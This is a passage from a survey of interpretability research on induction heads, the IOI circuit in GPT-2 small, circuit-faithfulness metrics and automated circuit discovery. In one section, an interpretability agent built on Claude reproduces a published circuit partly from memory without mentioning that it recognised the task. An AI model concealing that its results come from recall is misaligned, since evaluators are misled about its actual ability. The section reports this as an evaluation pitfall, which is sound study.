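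The researchers studied 34 models. Two series had one to six layers, one with MLPs and one without. A third, which they call full-scale, had six models with 4 to 40 layers and 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The fourth series used an altered form of attention. They also trained small models on a second dataset, made up only of books.

In every standard model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training. The difference between the two losses rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats, then stayed roughly constant. This happened between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, or 1 to 2 per cent of the way through training for the large models. (For the small ones, the range was 1 to 3 billion tokens, according to the paper's technical notes.) Induction heads formed in the same window. The change was large enough to cause a visible bump in the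 overall training loss curve. One-layer models formed no induction heads and showed no such change.

The effect on individual tokens also fits induction. During the change, models became much better at predicting "leys" in a repeated "Dursleys". They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Induction heads and the improvement in learning from context may appear together because they have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would make induction heads possible along with other mechanisms that use context. The timing is also less precise for the full-scale models. They had 200 snapshots of each small model's training but only 14 or 15 of each full-scale model's, and having fewer snapshots makes changes more likely to appear simultaneous.

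### Making induction easier or removing it

To go beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could support induction. Their "smeared key" models mix each position's key with the key before it:

new key(j) = s × key(j) + (1 − s) × key(j − 1)

Each head learns its own s between 0 and 1. With this change, the key at "urs" can include information about "D", so the model doesn't need a previous-token head. If induction drives the improvement, a one-layer model with this change should show it, and it did. In a two-layer model, the improvement came earlier than usual. The researchers conclude that induction is the minimal mechanism for the improvement, but note that larger models may have other mechanisms too.

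Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied how the mechanism forms in an even simpler setting. Their two-layer model reads a list of labeled items and has to give the label of one of them. They proved that, under certain assumptions, training changes the weights along only 19 directions, however large the model is. Only three of these mattered in practice. One makes each label attend to its item, another makes the final item attend to the matching label, and the third outputs that label. When they allowed only those three to change, the induction head formed slightly sooner. They also proved that the three always develop in the same order and that the total time this takes grows with the square of the context length.

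The proofs assume weights that start at zero and data with no preferred directions, so the exact results may not carry over to language models. Because the task was designed to require induction, the results help explain how induction heads form, but not how much in-context learning on ordinary text depends on them.

The strongest evidence on that question in the 2022 paper comes from removing heads from trained models. Olsson and colleagues ran each small model and saved its attention weights, then ran it again with those weights held fixed and one head's output set to zero. They repeated this for more than 50,000 combinations of head and snapshot. In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing most other heads increased the in-context learning score, apparently because the model got worse at ordinary prediction, which left more room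 for context to improve its predictions. Because the attention weights are fixed, the method misses a previous-token head's effect on a later head's attention.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes no ablations for the full-scale models, because the compute required grows faster than model size. Even in small models, ablation results are harder to interpret when the model has MLPs. An MLP may depend on several heads at once, so removing one head can have a misleadingly large or small effect.

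For the largest models, Olsson and colleagues instead looked for induction heads that do more than copy. In the 40-layer model, they found one that also helped translate between English, French and German. On random tokens it scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying, while a head specialized in literal copying scored 0.75 and 0.89. Another head worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. About 65 per cent of its attention from the colons went to earlier lines of the correct type. The researchers propose that such heads match and copy abstract features as simpler induction heads match and copy tokens. They chose these examples by hand, so the results show that induction heads can do this but not how common it is.

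The researchers graded their own evidence as follows.

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The lower right cell contains the claim that made the paper well known. For large models, the evidence for this claim is the timing of the sudden change and the similarity between small and large models in most of the measurements.

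### Anthropic's models and the open ones

Anthropic trained all 34 models itself. It made the small ones for this research and also used the full-scale ones in other projects. The paper does not offer their weights for download, so outsiders had to test its claims on other models. Most of the period's best-known findings came from open models, so induction heads are an exception.

The first evidence from open models appeared as another comment on the paper. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, applied the behavioural definition to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and found likely induction heads, mostly from the middle layers onward. His examples were head 20 in layer 21 of GPT-2 XL and head 0 in layer 12 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. When the first paragraph of Harry Potter was repeated, nearly every token in the repeat attended to the token that had followed it in the original.

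Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, later calculated an induction score for every head in 12 open models: the four sizes of GPT-2, seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 2 7B. The score is the share of attention that a head gives to the expected token in repeated random sequences. Scores were similar across model sizes. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for indirect object identification uses induction heads to signal a position.

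The same behaviour may come from a different mechanism in GPT-2. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of what they call pointer arithmetic. At the later "D", a head in an earlier layer attends to the first "D" and copies its position vector. The induction head's query then shifts that position forward by one, so the head attends to "urs". This mechanism, a form of Q-composition, requires position information in the residual stream. GPT-2 adds that information to its embeddings, but Anthropic's models did not, so they could not use this mechanism. The behavioural definition of an induction head covers both mechanisms, so meeting it does not show that a head in GPT-2 works like the ones Elhage and colleagues analysed.

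### Do induction heads explain few-shot learning?

In-context learning also commonly means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. For instance, a prompt may list several English words with their French translations and end with a new English word. Olsson and colleagues discuss this few-shot meaning but measured loss instead, because loss does not depend on which tasks are chosen. Their results show a limitation of this measure. After the sudden change, a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model had nearly the same score, although the large model predicted better throughout. Most of its advantage appeared within the first ten tokens, before the stretch of text that the score covers.

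Later research found a second type of head that matters for few-shot tasks. A function vector is the sum of certain heads' average outputs over many prompts for the same task. Adding it to the residual stream can make the model perform the task without useful examples. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) examined such heads in GPT-J. On few-shot prompts, the most influential ones attended most strongly to the answers in the examples, as one might expect of induction heads. But several did not show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens, so they do not meet the behavioural definition of an induction head.

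Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in ten-example prompts so that the examples were no longer informative. They then replaced one head's output with its average from correct prompts and measured how much this raised the model's output for the right answer. The top 2 per cent of heads by this measure had no overlap with the top 2 per cent by induction score in seven of the 12 models, and an overlap of 5 to 15 per cent in the others. The scores were still related. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high by function-vector score.

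This relation could make the results of a simple ablation misleading, because removing the top induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors. In Yin and Steinhardt's first experiment, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads. They then repeated the experiment but kept the top function-vector heads. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy about as little as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still caused a large drop, and the gap between the two types grew with model size. In the smallest model, Pythia 70M, the two types mattered about equally.

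The result was different on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, which was the difference between early and late loss. In models with at least 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank in larger models. The original finding therefore partly holds for that measure but does not extend to few-shot learning in larger models, though many readers had taken it to cover both.

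The comparison favours function-vector heads in one respect, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their effect on few-shot prompts but selected induction heads by their attention on random tokens. They used separate tasks for selection and testing, which guards against heads that help only on particular tasks but does not remove this difference in selection method. Their induction score also leaves out copying, which is half of the 2022 definition. Olsson and colleagues had found heads in their larger models that match prefixes but lower the logit of the matched token, and the score would count these as induction heads. Neither point explains why removing induction heads from larger models did no more harm than removing random heads.

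Induction may still matter during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many of them had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function-vector head to an induction head. They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps models learn the function-vector mechanism. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, and the direct test would be to remove induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still develop.

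Copying also seems to involve more than one mechanism. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words, which may span several tokens. The token-level heads are necessary for repeating nonsense, while the word-level heads handle tasks such as translating a word. When the researchers ablated the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied verbatim. Olsson and colleagues had found one head that both copied random tokens and helped with translation, and proposed that it did both through one general mechanism. Feucht and colleagues instead find two independent routes, and argue that the word-level heads may matter more for in-context learning in general.

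## The circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues, all at Redwood Research, studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They started from this behaviour and looked for every attention head that contributes to it, whereas work on induction heads started from a component and looked for the behaviours it explains. In the first version of their paper, dated 1 November 2022, they describe a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. Other researchers have tested this circuit repeatedly, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, calls the task the most replicated in its field.

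### The task and two ways to score it

Each test sentence opens with a clause that names two people, followed by a main clause that repeats one of the names. The repeated name ("John" in the example) is the subject, S, and its two occurrences are S1 and S2. The other name is the indirect object and the correct answer, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates, each with the two opening names in either order, and filled them from lists of 100 first names and 20 common words for places and objects. Every filler is a single token, so token positions line up across all sentences made from the same template.

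A model can solve the task by finding the names, dropping any name that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3 per cent of cases, with a mean logit difference of 3.56, but that does not show that it uses this method.

A later test of the same model, in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026), found a much lower accuracy, 79.7 per cent on 300 prompts. The paper describes this as within the range that Wang and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things. Wang and colleagues compare only the logits of the two names. Moghadasi and Ghaderi have the model generate text, always taking its most probable token, and count a success only if the first word is the right name. A continuation that starts with "the" therefore counts as a failure, even when "Mary"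 has a much higher logit than "John". The right name has a mean probability of only 49 per cent, so some failures of this kind are unsurprising.

Most of the failures came from prompts in which the person gave "the keys". Of these 45 prompts, 42 failed, compared with 19 of the other 255, possibly because "gave the keys to" often leads to a phrase such as "the house". Moghadasi and Ghaderi also found an internal feature that was active almost only on these prompts, which an automatic labelling system had named after cryptographic keys. Removing it did not restore accuracy on these prompts, which went from 6.7 to 4.4 per cent, so the feature accompanied the failures but does not explain them on its own. Over five random samples of prompts, overall accuracy ranged from 79.7 to 85.7 per cent.

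### Path patching

To find the heads involved, Wang and colleagues used the reference sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". A name should still come next, but no name repeats, so there is no right answer. They took the replacement values for ablation and path patching from these sentences. For mean ablation, they averaged these values separately for each template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a comma in another.

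Ordinary activation patching shows whether a head matters, but not which later components use its output. Path patching measures the effect of one component, the sender, on a chosen receiver. The receiver can be the final residual stream or one input of a later head, such as its queries. The procedure takes four runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the three-names sentence and store all internal values.
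2. Run it on the original sentence and store those values too.
3. Run the original sentence again with the sender's output replaced by its value from the three-names sentence and every other attention head held at its original value. Record what arrives at the receiver.
4. Run the original sentence a last time with the receiver set to the recorded value. Let everything after it run normally, and measure the logit difference.

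Holding the other heads fixed in the third run blocks every route through another head. The MLPs still recompute their outputs, so a "direct" effect in this paper can include effects that pass through MLPs. The researchers averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

They then worked backwards, first using the final residual stream as the receiver to find the heads that affect the logits directly. Those heads became the next receivers, and so on towards the start of the network.

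### Name movers

At the final "to", only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, so these heads favour the right name. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so they work against the right name.

Wang and colleagues call the first three heads name movers. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. Across 500 sentences, the more a head attended to a name, the more its output raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. To test whether the heads copy names in general, the researchers took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP and multiplied it by each head's output-value matrix, then by the unembedding. For all three heads, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent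 for an average head.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, also attend to the right name, but they lower its logit. With the sign of the output-value matrix reversed, they passed the same copying test 98 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for an average head.

A name mover head would copy "John" as readily as "Mary" if it attended to "John", so the main question is why these heads attend to "Mary".

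### S-inhibition heads and their two signals

Where a head attends depends on its queries and keys. The key at "Mary" can't depend on who gives the drink, because that comes later in the sentence, so it can hold little that is useful for the task. The researchers therefore looked for heads that change the name movers' queries at "to", and found four: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four together moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads because they normally keep attention off the subject. On average, they put 0.51 of their attention on the second "John".

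An S-inhibition head could tell the name movers to avoid the name "John", wherever it occurs, or to avoid a particular place in the sentence, whatever word is there. Wang and colleagues call the first a token signal and the second a position signal. To separate them, they patched in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences:

- "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Paul gave a drink to" has the repeated name in the same place but gives no information about "John".
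- "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" still repeats "John", but his first mention is now where "Mary" was.
- "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" reverses both signals.

Combining these changes gave six conditions, with the following mean logit differences between "Mary" and "John".

| Token signal | Position signal points to first "John" | Position signal points to "Mary" |
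|---|---|---|
| "John" | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| "Mary" | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal alone is enough to make the model prefer "John". Reversing the token signal alone halves the logit difference. A simple sum describes the whole table fairly well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

Here position is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and token is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. The formula's predictions differ from the six measured values by about 0.3 on average. With both signals reversed, the preference for "John" is nearly as strong as the original preference for "Mary", so the two signals account for most of what these heads do on this task.

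The position signal seems to encode the distance between the two mentions of "John". When the researchers patched in outputs from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance, the logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. They did not work out how the heads encode either signal.

### Where the position signal comes from

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" but write information about the position of the first, so earlier heads must have moved that information to the second "John". Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values identified four heads that act at that token.

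Two of the four heads, 0.1 and 3.0, attend to the first "John". Wang and colleagues call them duplicate-token heads. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to "went", the word after the first "John". This is the attention pattern of an induction head, and on repeated random tokens both heads also raised the logit of the token they attended to. But predicting "went" isn't useful at this point in the sentence, and the S-inhibition heads instead use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John". Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in a different role.

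Induction heads need information about the preceding token. Path patching on their keys at "went" identified heads 2.2 and 4.11, which also had the highest previous-token scores on random text. Olsson and colleagues had described a second possible mechanism in GPT-2, where an earlier head changes the induction head's queries. Wang and colleagues looked for this at the second "John" and found no significant effect. At least on these sentences, the induction heads in GPT-2 small appear to depend on their keys, as in Anthropic's small models.

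To test whether the duplicate-token and induction heads supply the position signal, the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with those from sentences where the repeated name's first mention was in a different position. The resulting drop in logit difference was at least 88 per cent as large as the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the name but kept its position, the figure was less than 8 per cent. The duplicate-token and induction heads therefore pass on the position of the first mention but very little about the name itself. The S-inhibition heads may get the name from the second "John", since they attend to it.

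Three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, affect where the S-inhibition heads attend. Their attention patterns resemble those of the duplicate-token and induction heads but are less clear, and Wang and colleagues call them fuzzy versions of those heads. The table lists the whole circuit, including the backup name movers described below.

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
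| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | records that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | marks the repetition and its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | marks the repetition and its position |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" | turns name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | raises the logit of "Mary" |
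| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | varies | mostly replaces missing name movers |

The evidence is weaker for the early heads than for the name movers. For the duplicate-token and induction heads, it comes from attention patterns and patching. The researchers did not have time to examine the weights of either class, for example to check whether the duplicate-token heads match identical tokens and copy positions.

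### Backup name movers

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, far less than expected if those heads produce the answer.

The researchers then searched again for heads that affect the logits directly, with the name movers still removed. Several heads that had contributed little before were now the main contributors, and head 10.7 now raised the logit difference instead of lowering it. They named eight heads backup name movers because these belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2 per cent, a threshold they call arbitrary. Before the removal, four of the eight already behaved like weaker name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one preferred the first "John", and one attended to the second "John" and lowered its logit.

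This is a serious problem for ablation as a measure of importance. A researcher who removed the name movers and looked only at the output would conclude that they hardly matter, even though the intact model relies mainly on them to produce the correct name. The measured change combines the loss of the removed component with the response of the remaining ones.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation comes from dropout, which was used to train GPT-2. Dropout sets randomly chosen values to zero during training so that the network cannot rely too much on any one of them. However, an informal analysis also found backup heads for the same task in GPT-Neo, which was trained without dropout. Dropout may make such heads stronger or more common, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The backup heads may have other main functions and happen to help with this task when the name movers are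 removed.

### Copy suppression in head 10.7

The negative name movers looked odd in 2022 because they made the model worse at the task. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, since a confident wrong prediction incurs a high loss in training. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it has one main function, and that its behaviour on the IOI sentences is a special case of that function.

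For example, given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict a word that has already appeared, such as "love". Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". On the IOI sentences, the name movers in layer 9 predict "Mary", which appears earlier in the text, so 10.7 lowers its logit in the same way, even though "Mary" is the correct answer.

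Part of the evidence comes from the head's weights alone. For 84.7 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token puts it among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. When the researchers used a token's unembedding vector as the query, which imitates a strong prediction of that token, the head attended most to the same token for 95.7 per cent of the vocabulary. They then removed everything from the head's output except these two functions and measured how far the model's predictions moved:

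effect explained = 1 − (KL divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (KL divergence with the head's direct effect removed)

On web text, this came to 76.9 per cent, leaving 23.1 per cent unexplained. It is also unclear from the account exactly when or how strongly the head becomes active. But the account covers the kind of text GPT-2 was trained on, whereas the IOI study covers 15 sentence templates.

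The evidence on the hedging idea is harder to interpret. McDougall and colleagues report that head 10.7 lowers the model's overconfidence while most heads raise it, which fits the idea. But they also report that removing the head's direct effect turns GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident overall, whereas removing a head that lowers overconfidence should make the model more overconfident. They say that any effect on confidence may be incidental.

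Copy suppression also explains part of the compensation that Wang and colleagues saw. Once the name movers are removed, nothing predicts "Mary" strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress and the logit difference recovers. McDougall and colleagues measured each later head's contribution before and after removing the name movers, and attributed 39 per cent of the recovery to 10.7 and 11.10. The backup heads compensate differently, by attending more to a name when the name movers are no longer there to copy it. Something in the name movers' output must control this attention, but it is mostly not the direction that raises the logit of "Mary", since removing that direction hardly changed most backup heads.

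This kind of compensation does not need dropout. McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. Unlike GPT-2 small, those models also use separate matrices for embedding and unembedding, so the weaker effect could be due to either difference or both.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Tracing information backwards can miss components, as it did with the backup heads, so Wang and colleagues set three criteria for a circuit. Let M be the whole model and C the circuit. For any set of heads, F is the mean logit difference when those heads are intact and every other head's output is replaced by its average over the three-names sentences. C∖K is the circuit without the heads in set K.

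**Faithfulness** requires the circuit to do the task about as well as the model, so the gap between their logit differences, |F(M) − F(C)|, should be small. The gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87 per cent of the model's logit difference.

**Completeness** requires the circuit and the full model to perform similarly when the same components are removed from both. For every subset K of the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small. Suppose a model has two separate mechanisms, either of which can do the task alone. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if a researcher removes that mechanism from both, the circuit fails while the model still does the task, which reveals that the circuit is missing the other mechanism.

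**Minimality** requires each head v in the circuit to have some set K of other heads such that removing v as well as K gives a noticeably different result from removing K alone. For head 8.10, K is the other three S-inhibition heads. Removing them leaves the circuit with a logit difference of 1.01, and removing 8.10 as well lowers it to 0.24. Every head passed at a threshold of 1 per cent of the original logit difference, but 9.0 and 11.9 passed only narrowly, with a change of 0.04 each.

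The circuit has too many subsets to test them all. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small incompleteness scores. The researchers then ran a greedy search. Starting with nothing removed, they repeatedly drew ten heads at random and removed the one that most widened the gap between circuit and model. This was their hardest test, and it showed that the circuit is incomplete, with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. One of the sets consisted of heads 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2, from three different classes, and the researchers could not say what such sets have in common.

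A circuit can be faithful to the full model and still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues built a simpler 13-head circuit by leaving out the backup, negative and fuzzy heads. Its gap to the full model was 0.1, smaller than the 26-head circuit's 0.46. But removing random subsets or whole classes of heads easily showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, which is the main argument for the larger one. Both circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search.

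### How much the 87 per cent depends on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the same circuit's faithfulness in several reasonable ways and got very different scores. Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections between heads, but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, the scores rose substantially. When they also limited the circuit to its specified token positions, the median score was well over 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit separated the names more strongly than the full model did. This version of the test is closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed in 2022.

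Replacing outputs with values from a single three-names sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Ablating at every token position, regardless of where each head is supposed to act, also lowered the score. The score rose when the averages were taken over more sentences; Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template. It also depended on which of the two names came first.

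The circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged across prompts before or after calculating the percentage recovered. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 out of 2.25, or 89 per cent recovery. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores by calculating the percentages first. Scores on single prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent, as expected when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

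Some choices about how to test a circuit have a right answer; for example, a claim about connections should be tested on connections. Other choices change what the circuit has to explain. Replacing activations with their averages over the three-names sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Zero ablation destroys that information, so to pass, a circuit would also have to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name. On this view, the 87 per cent figure depends on the test as well as the circuit, and should not be read as the share of GPT-2 small's behaviour that researchers understand.

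### The missing MLPs

All 26 components are attention heads. Wang and colleagues focused on attention because only attention moves information between positions. They did not alter the MLPs, the normalization steps or the embeddings in their main experiments, so all 12 MLPs were running as usual when they tested the circuit.

An appendix shows that ablating the first MLP alone makes the model prefer the wrong name. Ablating any one of the other 11 has little effect, but ablating all 11 together brings the logit difference to −1.1. McDougall and colleagues treat the first MLP's output as GPT-2's effective embedding, the representation of each word that later layers use. Nobody has a comparable account of what the other 11 contribute to this task.

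Wang and colleagues say that the circuit makes up 1.1 per cent of the model's pairs of head and token position. This is not the circuit's share of the whole model, because the count leaves out the MLPs, which the circuit needs and which hold about two thirds of the parameters in GPT-2's layers. The researchers also say that they do not fully understand why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

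### Sentences that repeat both names

If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a short sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one in which John gives her something. The mean logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name a higher logit in 23.4 per cent of cases, compared with 0.7 per cent on the normal sentences. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the logit difference was 3.64 and the error rate 0.4 per cent, so the added length does not explain the errors.

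The prediction came true, but the researchers acknowledge that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit, with enough effort. They also don't fully understand the failures, because the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", a pattern their analysis did not cover. The simple rule also doesn't explain why the model still gets three quarters of these sentences right.

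In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit itself on sentences of this kind, with 200 prompts for each form.

| Mentions of the right name | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

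The circuit should have failed on the last two rows, but it did better than the full model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how researchers isolate a circuit. In the original circuit, the duplicate-token and induction heads act only at the second "John". Testing the circuit means ablating everything else, including the same heads' output at the second "Mary". This removes the information that "Mary" is also repeated, so the S-inhibition heads can only suppress "John". Head 8.6 divides its attention between the two repeated names in the full model, but attends mainly to "John" in the isolated circuit. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking.

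Nainani and colleagues also searched for new circuits on the new sentences. These circuits contained the same heads as the original, with extra connections from the added words. They shared 92 per cent of their connections with the original for two mentions and 85 per cent for three. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. This is a fair description of the heads, which kept their roles, but the three-step rule cannot explain how the full model often finds the right name when both names are repeated.

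### Finding the circuit automatically

Researchers put a lot of work into tracing the circuit by hand, and it soon became the standard test for algorithms meant to find circuits automatically. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, which works backwards from the model's output, ablates one connection at a time and discards those whose ablation changes the output little. In the paper's main example on GPT-2 small, ACDC kept nine heads, which are sufficient to do the task. All nine are among the 26 heads in the published circuit. The chance of this would be less than one in ten million if the nine were picked at random from the model's 144 heads.

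The result confirms that the published circuit contains heads that matter, using a method that needs no theory of what they do. The nine heads were all previous-token heads, S-inhibition heads or name movers. The result gives less evidence about the other 17. McDougall and colleagues warn that methods for finding components that help with a task can overlook negative heads, and that backup heads make ablation results unreliable.

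Conmy and colleagues also measured the circuit found by hand in their own setup and got a logit difference of 3.24, which is 79 per cent of the full model's 4.11. The gap between this and the original 87 per cent is another sign of how much the figure depends on the setup.

A correct algorithm can also score badly against an answer key of this kind. Miller and colleagues show this with small transformers compiled from a known program, so the true circuit is known. In one of them, a connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing, but setting it to zero breaks the program, so the connection belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. Conmy and colleagues had used the zero-ablation circuit to grade algorithms that replace values with those from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues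 used the same ablation for the algorithms and the answer key, and made all three algorithms work on connections, each recovered the circuit perfectly. The same caution applies to *CircuitKIT*, which compares the heads found by six algorithms with the published classes.

### Language models that already know the answer

The newest automated systems are also meant to explain what each head does. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. For the IOI task, they gave it 18 heads (the published circuit without the backup name movers) and let it run the logit lens, activation patching and attention plots. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge whether its explanations matched the published ones. Across six circuits from earlier papers, the system looked competitive with human researchers.

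Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, without letting it run any experiments. Claude listed the classes of heads, their functions and the head numbers. The name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and previous-token heads were all correct. Its list of duplicate-token heads included the correct three and two incorrect ones. GPT-5 also showed signs of recalling the circuit. During the system's normal work, Claude did not mention that it recognised the task and mostly avoided the paper's terms, so none of this was obvious.

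Haklay and colleagues tested how much the system relied on memory by mixing the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. This would not have affected a system that only reproduced the paper's findings from memory. Accuracy changed little until shuffled values made up about 70 per cent of the mixture, then fell substantially. The system was evidently using its data, but its stability at lower noise levels could come from memory or from a pattern still detectable in the noisy data. A good score on this circuit is therefore weak evidence that the same system could explain an unpublished one.

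Haklay and colleagues propose a way to test groupings of heads without knowing the correct grouping. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They swapped heads pair by pair and scored each grouping from −1 to 1, where a high score means that heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. The six published classes scored 0.21, random groupings averaged −0.28, and Claude's groupings averaged 0.03. This gives Wang and colleagues' classes some support that does not depend on interpreting attention patterns, though 0.21 is modest, and heads within a class are far from identical.

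## Locating factual recall in GPT-2 XL by causal tracing

GPT-2 XL has to supply "Seattle" from its weights to complete "The Space Needle is in downtown", whereas GPT-2 small can complete "John gave a drink to" by choosing between names already in the prompt. In February 2022, Meng and colleagues tried to find where in the network GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, damages the model's information about the subject of a sentence and then repairs one internal value at a time. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall the fact at the last token of the subject's name. Later studies mostly support their conclusions about the token and the importance of MLPs, but give weaker support for the middle layers and suggest that attention does more than copy the result.

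### Three runs on one prompt

Meng and colleagues treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, which here are the Space Needle, its location and Seattle. They run the model on the same prompt three times.

1. In the clean run, GPT-2 XL reads the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle". The researchers store the residual stream at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings. The model loses information about the subject and will probably give a wrong answer.
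3. In the restored run, they start from the noisy embeddings again, but at one token and one layer they replace the residual stream with its clean value. Everything after that point runs without further intervention.

Two differences in probability summarize the result:

total effect = P(Seattle, clean) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

indirect effect = P(Seattle, restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

Suppose the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 60 per cent in the clean run, 5 per cent in the corrupted run and 35 per cent in a third run, which is corrupted except for one restored state. The total effect is 55 percentage points, and the indirect effect of that state is 30 points. Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows which states can restore the answer. Vig and colleagues had patched in the opposite direction, putting one altered value into a normal run.

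### Averages over 1,000 facts

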